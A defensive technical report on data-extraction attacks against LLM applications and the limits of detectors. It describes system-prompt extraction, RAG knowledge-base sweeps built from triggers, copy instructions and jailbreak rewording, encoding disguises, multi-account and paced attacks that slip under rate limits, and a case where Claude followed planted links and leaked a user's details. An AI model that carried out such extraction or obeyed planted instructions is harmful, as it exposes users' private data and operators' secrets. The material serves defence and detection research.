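# Detecting Data-Extraction Attacks on LLM Applications

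## What can be extracted from an LLM application, and by what kinds of attack?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Most people use one through an LLM application, a product such as a customer-service chatbot or a search tool for a firm's own files. The application combines the model with instructions, data sources and often tools through which it can act. An extraction attack is an attempt to obtain data from an LLM application that the person or program asking has no right to have.

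OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks the main security risks in software, drew on thousands of real incidents for its current list of risks to LLM applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, disclosure of sensitive information ranks second on that list, behind prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that overrides its developer's instructions. Operators can look for extraction attacks in requests, conversations, answers and the model's actions. How much each of these reveals depends on how the application works.

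### One request through a support assistant

A company's support assistant might combine a model with a system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions, which the model reads before the user's message), a knowledge base of company documents, a memory of earlier conversations, and a tool that sends email. A customer might write that a refund is late and ask the assistant to email the refund policy.

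*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual components of the text that an application assembles for the model: system instructions, conversation history, the user's message, retrieved content and tool output. Any secrets in these components therefore reach the model in the same input as a stranger's question, and often little more than the model's training and instructions prevents it from repeating the secrets in its reply.

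The retrieved content comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches passages from a document store, the knowledge base, and gives them to the model to answer from. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the standard mechanism in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. Software converts every document in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. It converts the customer's message in the same way and returns the few documents with the nearest embeddings. In this example, it should return the refund policy.

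Memory works much like a second knowledge base. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term from long-term memory. Short-term memory holds the recent steps of the current conversation and empties when a new one starts. Long-term memory is a persistent database that the application searches by similarity. Many products run this search automatically, so the customer never sees that the assistant has looked up, for example, a complaint from last year.

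To send the email, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function. It chooses a tool, then turns the customer's words into arguments, here a recipient and the message text. The tool's result goes back to the model, which may call another tool or write its final answer. Common agent frameworks stop this loop after 5 to 20 tool calls per user request. The application also stores a record of the interaction in memory.

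A detector can sit at four points on this route:

- At the incoming request, it has the customer's words before the model acts on them, and no information about the result.
- Over the session history, it can compare a message with the ones before it. A session is the ordered series of requests and answers that the application attributes to one user or conversation.
- At the outgoing answer, it can compare the reply with the system prompt or the retrieved passages before the customer reads it.
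- At the tool call, it can check what data the model is about to send, and where. Data that leaves by email need never appear in the conversation.

### What there is to take

The system prompt is the most studied target. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has a separate entry for system prompt extraction because these prompts can be valuable intellectual property. A stolen prompt also helps the attacker with the next attack, since it shows which requests the model must refuse and which exceptions it allows. OWASP's matching category, "hidden context exposure", also covers developer instructions, policy information and tool descriptions.

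In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent try 28 questioning tactics on 41 commercial models and reported success on all of them. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, while 29% were detailed paraphrases and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and some generic guidelines. For most targets, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts agreed with one another. Repeated generic answers could pass that test. The result for Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant, is more reliable because its real prompt is public. The extracted text scored 0.87 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

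Knowledge bases can hold customer records, medical files and internal reports. A survey cited by He and colleagues examined 1,331 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. It found leaks in 618 of them, exposing 3,645 files, including a bank's internal audit records. Knowledge bases are hard to guard because a RAG application is meant to pass on what its documents contain. An attacker may copy every document by collecting answers that would each be appropriate for an ordinary customer, such as a paragraph of the refund policy.

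Long-term memory can contain a user's health, finances and private conversations. Large providers tie each user's memory to an identifier so that no other user can query it, but Gao and colleagues showed that private memories can still leak inside tool calls. The databases, files and search indexes behind tools are similarly exposed, and MITRE notes that an agent may have access to sources its users cannot reach directly. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovered an average of 74.3% of the records behind such tools only by asking the agent questions.

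Memorised training data differs from the other assets because it is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and would be there without the application. In 2023 researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to output training text verbatim. Developers have since worked on refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking for more. They then measured the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, this share reached 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude complied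 after 258 scrambled variants of the instruction, and GPT-4.1 after 5,179, which is enough for a simple count of requests to reveal the attack. The Harry Potter results were far from typical, as most attempts across eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

A match with training text does not prove memorisation, since a model may produce a predictable sentence by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Llama 2 13B, an older open model, reproduced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also produced a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Text that cannot have been in the training data therefore gives a baseline for chance matches. Reproducing a single sentence may not exceed that baseline, although reproducing most of a novel easily does.

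The last asset is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which providers usually withhold or show only in summary. This reasoning is good material for training a rival model. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes attackers who ask a model to show its reasoning on hard problems, to correct someone else's reasoning, or to explain in full how it grades an answer. They may also collect ordinary answers in bulk to copy the model's behaviour. In a distillation campaign, someone gathers one model's outputs or reasoning at scale, without permission, to train another. Teachers and researchers make the same requests for honest reasons, which the Forum names as a major obstacle to detection.

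### Six patterns of attack

Nayan and colleagues distinguish three terms that security writers often confuse. Prompt injection overrides the application's instructions, jailbreaking gets past the model's safety restrictions, and extraction refers to what the attacker obtains. Injection and jailbreaking can both be used for extraction, but success at one does not carry over to another. When He and colleagues used two leading jailbreak methods against a RAG application, both largely failed.

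In the simplest extraction attack, the attacker explicitly asks for the hidden instructions in a single message, with or without a pretext, so all the evidence is in that message. This often works. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, asking a model one direct question about itself worked on 33 of the 41 models.

A sweep tries to extract the contents of a whole document store. The attacker sends a long series of requests, each telling the model to repeat what it has retrieved, and changes the topic every time to reach documents not yet seen.

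A subtler attack gathers information through a series of questions that each look harmless. Zang and colleagues contrast two people using a medical assistant. The first asks whether a cough could be a cold, and then how to treat a cold. The second asks for the main symptoms of the common cold, then for those of heart disease, and requests source-level evidence each time. The second person is collecting information topic by topic rather than trying to resolve one health problem, although either question alone could come from a careful student.

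Attackers can also disguise their requests and the model's answers by using another language or an encoding such as Base64, which rewrites data as a string of letters and digits. MITRE lists both methods among common disguises. He et al. had models alter the spacing of their output, and two checks that compare answers with the retrieved documents then caught none of the leaks.

In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides commands in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported a case from July in which a planted page offered Anthropic's Claude an alphabetical set of links. Claude gave away its user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found inside fetched pages.

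Finally, an attacker can spread a campaign over many accounts so that each one reveals little of it. Distillation campaigns are often spread out this way. A detector that groups requests by session cannot link them across accounts, and Nayan and colleagues explicitly exclude cooperating accounts from their detector's scope.

| Pattern | Usual asset | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| One explicit request | System prompt, protected reasoning | The wording of one message; protected text in the answer |
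| Sweep of a store | Knowledge base, memory | Many requests with a fixed instruction and a shifting topic; long verbatim answers |
| Harmless questions that add up | Data behind tools, knowledge base, system prompt | Nothing in any one message; the breadth and order of questions over a session |
| Another language or encoding | Any | Unusual characters or a switch of language; an answer that matches protected text only after decoding or translation |
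| Planted instructions | Memory, private files, data behind tools | An innocent user message; a tool call that carries private data to an unexpected place |
| Many accounts | Protected reasoning, model behaviour, large stores | Unremarkable accounts whose requests resemble one another when compared |

Real attacks mix these. A sweep in translated requests from twenty accounts belongs in three rows at once.

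### How an attack empties a knowledge base

Among these attacks, sweeps of knowledge bases are the most clearly described in published work. He et al. divide such an attack into three parts: a retrieval trigger, an extraction instruction and a jailbreak operator. An outsider cannot request a document by number, because a RAG application chooses documents by their similarity to the message. The attacker therefore includes a retrieval trigger, which is text close in meaning to documents not yet seen. The extraction instruction tells the model to reproduce the retrieved text instead of answering from it, and the jailbreak operator rewords that instruction so that the model does not refuse. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it for the whole attack and change only the trigger.

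Their own attack, SECRET, automates all three. One language model proposes wordings while another scores the target's replies. For triggers, SECRET starts with random passages of public text. When a passage brings up a private document, SECRET writes new triggers related to that document, on the assumption that there are similar records nearby. It returns to random text when the related triggers stop bringing up new documents.

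To count successes, the researchers need a rule for when a document has got out. They say that a response *r* has leaked a document *d* when

dist(*d*, φ(*r*)) ≤ τ

Here φ picks the copied text out of the response, dist measures how far the copy differs from the original, and τ is the largest difference allowed. They use normalised Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by length. If τ is 0.1, a copy of a 1,000-character record can contain about 100 wrong characters and still count. The attacker aims to collect as many different documents as possible within a fixed number of requests.

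The tests covered 16 set-ups, combining four models, two collections of 1,000 private records (emails and medical consultations), and applications with and without an instruction against disclosure. Each request retrieved ten records, so a perfect attack would need 100 requests. On the medical records, with the defensive instruction in place, SECRET extracted 34% to 49% after about 300 requests, depending on the model. Five earlier attacks extracted nothing from two of the four models. SECRET also extracted nothing when the researchers ran it on the models without a knowledge base, which rules out memorised training data as the source. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products.

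A further experiment, on GPT-4o mini, measured how much each part of the attack contributed. With random triggers and a plain instruction, the model refused every request. Better wording alone raised the yield to 32.5%, and adding the adaptive search for neighbouring records raised it to 54.2%.

The definition misses paraphrased text. When the researchers had another model summarise the documents before the main model read them, extraction fell to zero by this definition, but the output still scored 0.91 for similarity in meaning to the originals. A summary can still reveal a patient's diagnosis, and a detector that looks only for copied text would miss it.

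### Attempts, leaks and error rates

Detecting an extraction attempt is different from detecting a leak. AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built, examines only incoming requests, so it can flag a session that resembles extraction but can't show whether the system prompt got out. A canary is a marker placed in protected data so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. For example, the support company might add an invented customer to its records. If that name turns up in an answer or in data offered for sale, data has escaped. The canary doesn't detect failed attempts or thefts that don't include the invented record.

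Prevention doesn't always require detection. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover hidden context, keeping passwords and access tokens out of it, and never using it as the only control on who may do what. Instructing the model not to reveal its prompt is much weaker. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on four leading models, a simple instruction of this kind reduced the similarity of the extracted text to the original by 6.0%, and a long explanation of known attack tactics reduced it by 18.4%. Blocking flagged requests is also prevention, but it can only be as effective as the detector.

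A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. Suppose the support assistant receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of them attacks. A detector that flags 90 of the attacks has a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 99 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, its false-positive rate is 1%, and more than half of the day's 189 alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were attacks, the same rates would make about eleven in twelve alarms false. Real detectors can have much higher false-positive rates. In tests by He and colleagues, a detector called DataSentinel caught the SECRET prompts written for two of the four models, but it also flagged 96.1% of a set of complex, harmless prompts.

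Both rates also depend on what the tester counts. If the tester counts sessions, an alarm on the hundredth request of a sweep counts as a success. By that point in the medical tests with defenses in place, SECRET had extracted between 19% and 30% of the records.

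## Why can no single detector cover every extraction attack?

Each detector checks only part of an interaction. A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make in a given period, uses the number of requests but not their content. An intent judge, a model that decides whether a user is trying to extract data, may check a single message without the reply. If attacks and ordinary use look the same in the part a detector checks, it can't tell them apart.

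An attacker trying to copy a support assistant's whole knowledge base might, as one step, ask about refunds for damaged goods. A customer with a broken kettle might send the same message. A detector that reads only that message must flag both people or neither, whatever threshold its operator sets.

### The limit set by the detector's input

The same reasoning applies when attacks and ordinary requests overlap only partly. Let A(x) be the share of attacks that give the detector the input x, and L(x) the share of legitimate requests that do so. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

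TV(A, L) = ½ Σ |A(x) − L(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The distance is 0 if both groups produce every input equally often, and 1 if they have no input in common. For any detector,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, L)

A detector can be treated as a list of inputs to flag. Each input x on the list adds A(x) to the detection rate and L(x) to the false-positive rate, so it changes the difference between the two rates by A(x) − L(x). The difference is largest when the list contains exactly the inputs that are more common among attacks than among legitimate inputs, and it then equals the total variation distance between A and L.

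Suppose, for example, that a detector checks only whether a message asks for text word for word, and that 60% of attacks and 10% of legitimate requests do this. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the detector flags every such message, its detection rate is 60% and its false-positive rate is 10%, so the gap between them reaches the limit of 50 points. It could catch more attacks by also flagging some of the other messages at random, but to detect 90% of attacks it would have to flag three-quarters of the other messages, which would raise its false-positive rate to 77.5%. If attackers asked for exact wording only as often as customers do, the distance would fall to zero and the detector would do no better than chance.

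Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same limit for detectors of AI-written text. If the two groups are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can reach is ½ × (1 − TV). In the example this is 25%, the average of 40% missed attacks and 10% false alarms. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) notes that the limit holds for any two distributions.

Perfect detection requires a distance of 1, meaning that no legitimate request produces an input that an attack could produce. Operators can sometimes get close to this by changing the data, for example by adding a canary that ordinary answers should never contain.

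More often, a signal is real but has several causes. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so editing by an AI made them look more human. Several early detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language can be predictable too. An intent judge that treats a request for sources as suspicious would similarly mistake careful students for attackers.

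Additional evidence can raise the limit. Schnell points out that the best possible detector never does worse when it receives everything it had before and something more. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a guaranteed minimum for repeated observations. If one message gives a distance of δ, then n independent messages give a distance of at least

1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2)

With δ = 0.1, a detector that reads one message is nearly useless. The guaranteed distance is 0.55 for 300 messages, about the length of the sweeps He and colleagues tested, and 0.99 for 1,000 messages.

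Messages in a real conversation depend on one another, which can help the detector. Suppose each legitimate user of the medical assistant described earlier asks two questions about the same illness. Half the users ask about colds and half ask about heart disease. An attacker who is collecting records asks one question about each, in random order. A single question is equally likely to be about either illness whether it comes from a legitimate user or the attacker, so the distance for one message is 0. For the pair it is 1, because only the attacker changes topic. Real patients change topic too, so in practice the distance for the pair would fall somewhere in between.

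### Which defence stopped which attack

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how much different defences cover. The study used four small test servers, or endpoints, that imitate an LLM application:

- The first has no defences. It repeats the user's text, reveals its system prompt and planted credentials on request, and shows its list of tools to anyone.
- The second adds only a refusal filter, which checks requests against eight text patterns from known attacks and answers any match with a fixed refusal.
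- The third adds only budget controls. It limits answers to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), accepts one model name, and allows five requests per second from each internet address.
- The fourth, the full stack, has both sets of defences. It also requires a login for the tool list and removes credentials and personal data from requests and answers.

A scanning program sent 17 scripted attacks to each server and repeated the whole test ten times. It tried each attack at several addresses on the server and recorded a finding whenever a response showed vulnerable behaviour, so one attack could produce several findings. The totals were 40 findings with no defence, 25 with the refusal filter, 6 with budget controls and 0 with the full stack.

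Maiorano sorted the findings into five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list:

- Prompt injection (LLM01) had six probes, all of them jailbreaks that used pretexts or disguised text.
- Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), as OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* defines it, covers personal details, credentials and confidential business data that a model may expose in its output. The three probes asked for planted examples of such data.
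- Excessive agency (LLM06) means that an application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needs, so a mistaken or manipulated model can do damage. In an example from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a malicious email makes an assistant search its user's inbox and forward private information. The three probes looked for unprotected tool lists and for tools that could send or delete things.
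- System prompt leakage (LLM07) had two probes, which asked for the prompt verbatim or tried to reconstruct it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that attackers can infer many of the rules from an application's behaviour without ever obtaining the wording.
- Unbounded consumption (LLM10) means uncontrolled use of the model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes high running costs, overloaded services and attempts to copy a model by collecting its outputs. The three probes requested an enormous answer, a more expensive model, and ten responses within a second.

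According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight, so these numbers don't match the current ranking.

| Category (2025 number) | Probes | No defence | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection (LLM01) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
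| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (LLM07) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

A detector can't catch requests it doesn't receive. The probes in the excessive agency row requested the tool list from a separate address, so the filter on chat messages never received them. The login requirement stopped them without detecting anything.

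The column for budget controls is more surprising, because these controls do not examine the content of requests. They removed 34 findings, of which only 10 concerned consumption, the problem they were meant to solve. The other 24 disappeared because the scanner sent its probes in quick succession from one address, and the server rejected any requests beyond five per second. The rate limit hid the underlying leaks without fixing them. Maiorano notes that an operator who later removes the limit for heavy users would expose those leaks without warning.

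A second experiment separated these effects. Maiorano assembled 60 probes and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each. When Maiorano sent the requests at full speed, the two servers with rate limits appeared to block 98% to 100% of them. Adding a 0.3-second pause between requests kept them below the limit, and the budget controls then blocked none of the 60 originals or 300 paraphrases.

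The refusal filter blocked 6 of the 60 originals and 5 of the 300 paraphrases. It had removed every finding of system prompt leakage in the first experiment, but in this larger set it blocked only 2 of 8 requests for the system prompt and none of their 40 paraphrases. The full stack blocked the same number of requests as the filter alone because its other defences protect the tool list or edit the answer.

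Maiorano also recorded what a network monitor could detect from response codes alone. The refusal-only server scored zero, the same as the undefended one, because its filter sent refusals with the code for a successful request. Such a monitor would miss every attack that the filter caught.

These percentages are a poor guide to real products. The servers were stubs that gave the same response every time, so the ten runs produced identical counts and didn't measure how much a real model's behaviour varies. The set of probes was also small. The refusal filter matched keywords, and Maiorano instructed Gemini to avoid the original trigger words, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. The test didn't include an intent judge, which might have recognised the paraphrases.

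A fifth server, with Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full stack, blocked requests at the same rates as the filter alone. Gemini may still have refused some of the remaining requests, because the test recognised only one fixed refusal phrase and would have missed any other wording. The rate-limit result is easier to generalise, because any control that only counts requests will miss an attacker who stays below its limit.

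### Independent and shared misses

Operators can combine detectors, but the benefit depends on whether the detectors miss different attacks. Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks. If all three miss the same attacks, 20% still get through, and the second and third detectors can only add false alarms.

Most combinations fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that receive the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, both miss

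p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two detectors that each miss 20%, the joint miss rate is 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. Correlation therefore reduces the gain from a second detector, but some gain remains as long as that detector catches anything the first one misses.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often two detectors missed the same actions, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them labeled as actions to block. A set of 174 text rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the observed rate was 1.3%, or 7 actions. Two language model judges did much worse as a pair. Each missed 10.5%, so independent misses would overlap on 1.1% of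 the actions, but both judges missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. In the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

The judges may share misses because some actions are hard for any language model to assess. Yang estimated that this difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess, depending on the method, and could not identify the cause of the rest. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

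A detector's accuracy alone is also a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang extended the rule set with patterns for cloud services, its misses fell by about a fifth, but when combined with any three of the judges, the larger rule set caught nothing that the original had not. Independent misses aren't enough either. On a separate collection that included many cloud-service actions, the original rules missed 52.9%, so even if their misses had been perfectly independent of a judge's, they would have let through about half of what the judge missed.

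Yang's results give limited support for combining different kinds of detector. Yang found no association between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but the data were too limited to establish independence. The actions also covered many kinds of harm besides data extraction, and nobody adapted them to evade the detectors, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

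Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers that adapted to each defence, and their findings are less encouraging. They tested seven jailbreak safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. When they sent the same attack prompts to every safeguard, four of the seven changed almost none of the model's responses. Estimates based on each safeguard's separate results also overstated the full stack's safety in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

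The limit from total variation also applies to combinations of detectors. Several detectors that read the same message act as one detector, because together they produce a single set of flagged messages. Combining them may bring them closer to the limit, as it did with Yang's rules and judges, but they can't exceed it. To raise the limit, an operator has to supply different evidence, such as the session history, the answer or the tool calls. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends fixed controls that don't rely on detection, such as minimal tool permissions and a list of approved network destinations.

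### Each detector against each pattern of attack

The matrix below assumes each detector works alone. The rate limit counts requests from one account, the intent judge reads one user message, and the session check reads the requests in one session. The output check compares an answer with protected text, and the tool-call check reads a call's arguments and destination. The matrix entries are inferred from these inputs and are not measured detection rates.

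| Attack pattern | Rate limit | Intent judge | Session check | Output check | Tool-call check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit request | No: one message is normal volume | Yes: the wording reveals the aim | Little help: there may be no earlier messages | Yes for copied text; no for rules inferred from behaviour | No: the attack needs no tool |
| Sweep of a store | Yes if fast; no if the attacker stays below the cap | Partly: an instruction to copy is visible, but the repetition is not | Yes: the instruction stays fixed while the topic shifts | Yes for long copied passages; no for summaries | Only if the application searches the store through tool calls |
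| Harmless questions that add up | No: the pace can match ordinary use | No: an ordinary user could ask any of them | Yes, if the range or order of questions is unusual | No: each answer is acceptable alone | Partly: the calls show which records the model reads, but each call looks normal |
| Another language or encoding | Unaffected: counting does not depend on wording | Only if the judge can read the language or decode the text | Partly: a switch is visible, but comparing topics may require translation | No, unless software first decodes or translates the answer | Partly: the destination stays readable, but the data may not |
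| Planted instructions | No: one innocent request can trigger the attack | No: the command is in a document, not the user's message | No: the user's requests look normal | No, if the data leaves through a tool and never appears in the answer | Yes, if private data is going to an unexpected destination |
| Many accounts | No: each account stays below its cap | Partly: suspicious wording is visible, but the scale is not | No: each session holds a small part of the campaign | Partly: copied text is visible, but ordinary answers collected in bulk are not | Partly: a suspicious call is visible, but the total across accounts is not |

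## What do rate limits and volume monitoring catch?

Counting requests is the easiest way to look for an extraction attack, because the operator's software doesn't have to interpret any messages. Operators use the counts for rate limits, which reject requests above a cap, and for volume monitoring, which accepts requests but alerts someone when a count looks unusual. Monitoring can use lower thresholds because it doesn't lock customers out. Both methods work only if the attack requires many requests and the operator can tell which requests to count together.

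### Two ways to enforce a cap

The crudest limit uses a fixed window. The support assistant counts each account's requests from midnight and rejects the 101st. Someone can get around this by sending 100 requests just before midnight and another 100 just after. A sliding window closes that gap by always covering the previous 24 hours. The server stores the time of every request it accepts, and when a new one arrives it takes three steps:

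1. It deletes every stored time that is more than 24 hours old.
2. It counts the times that remain.
3. If there are fewer than 100, it accepts the request and stores the current time. Otherwise it rejects the request.

Storing the time of every accepted request lets a rate limiter ensure that no 24-hour period contains more than 100 of them. This takes memory, so a common shortcut is to keep only two totals per account, one for today and one for yesterday. At 6 a.m., three-quarters of the last 24 hours fall in yesterday, so an account with 80 requests yesterday and 30 today gets an estimate of 0.75 × 80 + 30 = 90 and can make about ten more. The estimate is wrong if yesterday's requests all came in the evening.

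The other standard method is the token bucket. Its tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of words that a model reads, and it is easier to think of them as credits. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *B* credits and refills at *r* credits per minute. When a request arrives, the server does the following:

1. It adds *r* credits for every minute since the last request, without going above *B*.
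2. If the bucket holds at least one credit, it removes one and accepts the request.
3. If the bucket is empty, it rejects the request.

In any period of *T* minutes, at most *B* + *rT* requests get through, where *B* is the most credits an account can hold and *r* is the number it regains each minute. Suppose *B* is 10, *r* is 1, and each request uses one credit. A customer who asks four quick questions at noon has six credits left, and nine by 12:03. If a script then takes over the account and sends 30 requests at once, nine succeed and 21 fail. After that, one request can succeed each minute. This limit suits people, who tend to ask several questions together and then stop, but a script that paces its requests can still make about 1,450 in its first day.

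### What to count, and under whose name

Requests are easiest to count, but one may return a sentence and another ten pages. A cap on tokens accounts for this difference. The server can use the same bucket and remove credits in proportion to the length of the answer. A token cap is well suited to catching sweeps of a knowledge base, because an attacker who wants verbatim copies has to make the model write them out.

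An application that uses retrieval can also count the distinct passages that each account's requests have retrieved. A customer who asks ten questions about one refund will mostly retrieve the same few passages, while a sweep keeps retrieving new ones. An attacker can reword or slow down the requests, but still has to make the application retrieve 5,000 different passages to obtain them. A high count isn't proof of an attack, since an auditor or a new employee may also read widely.

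Every count must also be tied to an identifier, and each of the usual identifiers sometimes merges different people or splits one person into several. In the table, an API key is the credential that a program uses to send requests through an application programming interface (API).

| Counted by | Merges | Splits |
|---|---|---|
| Account | People who share one subscription | One person with several accounts |
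| API key | All users of an application that runs on the key | A customer with several keys |
| Network address | Everyone in an office or university | Someone who sends traffic through many home connections |
| Organisation | All its staff and products | A company that acts through resellers or shell companies |

Monitoring usage per account is less reliable than it looks, because an account may not correspond to one user. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that gives people in China access to American models. Intermediaries register accounts in bulk, split the quota of one premium subscription among several customers, and generate fake identity documents. If the documents fail, they recruit people in low-income countries to complete the verification in person.

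### How long it takes to empty a knowledge base

Suppose the support assistant's knowledge base holds 10,000 passages and each query returns five of them at random. One query misses any given passage with probability 1 − 5/10,000 = 0.9995, so after *n* queries the attacker can expect to have collected a share of

1 − 0.9995ⁿ

Setting this to one half gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9995, or about 1,400 queries. Collecting everything takes much longer because most of the later queries return passages that the attacker already has. When a single passage is missing, each query has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. Adding up the expected wait for each new passage gives

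(10,000 / 5) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 19,600 queries

The table shows how long the sweep takes under different limits. The third column uses the example bucket, which refills at one credit per minute.

| Share collected | Queries | One account, one request a minute | One account, 100 requests a day | 20 accounts, 100 requests a day each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1,400 | 23 hours | 14 days | 17 hours |
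| 90% | 4,600 | 3 days | 46 days | 2.3 days |
| 99% | 9,200 | 6 days | 92 days | 4.6 days |
| 100% | 19,600 | 14 days | 196 days | 10 days |

Rate limits over short windows offer little protection. Under the limit in Maiorano's test servers, five requests per second from each address, an attacker could extract half the store in under five minutes. A daily cap of 100 requests would stretch the same theft to two weeks, which gives the operator time to notice. But an attacker who sends 99 requests a day never triggers the cap, so somebody still has to look for the attack. The delay also helps more with data that may be out of date in two weeks, such as a price list, than with medical records.

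A daily cap of 100 requests won't stop an attacker who gets the model to repeat a password from its system prompt in the first reply. Even an unreliable attack can succeed within the cap. If a request works 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Caps do help against attacks that need thousands of attempts. It took 5,179 variants of an instruction to get GPT-4.1 to continue a Harry Potter novel, and at 100 a day those attempts would have taken 52 days.

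### Attacks that need fewer queries

In practice, retrieval returns some passages often and others for almost no question, so an attacker has to search for the passages that rarely come up. Better searching takes fewer queries, and researchers have been competing to reduce the number needed.

The most efficient published attack of this kind is SNAPRAG, by Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026). They tested it on five RAG applications, each of which held 1,000 passages, used a small open model and returned three, five or ten passages per query. SNAPRAG collected half of each store in 208 to 997 queries, and between 68.5% and 96.9% within the full limit of 1,000 or 2,000 queries. The researchers counted a passage as collected if the extracted text overlapped enough with the original wording, so some copies were imperfect.

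SNAPRAG needed 1.18 to 1.98 times fewer queries than the better of two earlier attacks on each application. The paper's headline figure, up to 6.77 times fewer, comes from comparing it with the weaker attack on one application. SNAPRAG is also much less efficient than random retrieval. For a store of 1,000 passages, the formula above gives 69 to 231 queries to retrieve half, depending on how many passages each query returns, and SNAPRAG needed three to seven times as many. An operator who uses that formula to set a limit is therefore assuming a stronger attacker than SNAPRAG.

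The attack's pace matters as much as its total number of queries. In separate runs that measured cost, Coşğun and colleagues found that SNAPRAG averaged 95 to 439 seconds per query, mostly because it prepares its queries carefully. At that pace, extracting half of each store took about a day, and a limit of one query a minute would rarely have interfered. A limit of 100 queries a day would have stretched the extraction to three to ten days.

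Those runs also show why it matters whether a limit counts requests or tokens. On a collection of COVID-19 research papers, SNAPRAG needed 209 queries to collect half the store, while an earlier attack, RAGThief, needed 260. But SNAPRAG made the application write more text, 681,000 tokens against 565,000, or about 3,300 tokens per answer. A cap of 100 requests a day would have stretched the SNAPRAG attack over three days, while a cap of 50,000 output tokens a day would have stretched it over two weeks. If an ordinary support answer runs to 300 tokens, a customer could still ask more than 160 questions a day under the token cap.

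Counting distinct documents can also reveal attacks that don't copy text. RAGCrawler, another earlier attack, asks natural questions and collects facts from the answers without requesting copies. Over 1,000 queries, it led the five applications to retrieve between 38% and 84% of their passages in useful answers, but obtained at most 1% in nearly their original wording. A check for copied text would have found very little, and token counts might have looked normal, but the number of distinct passages retrieved would have climbed into the hundreds.

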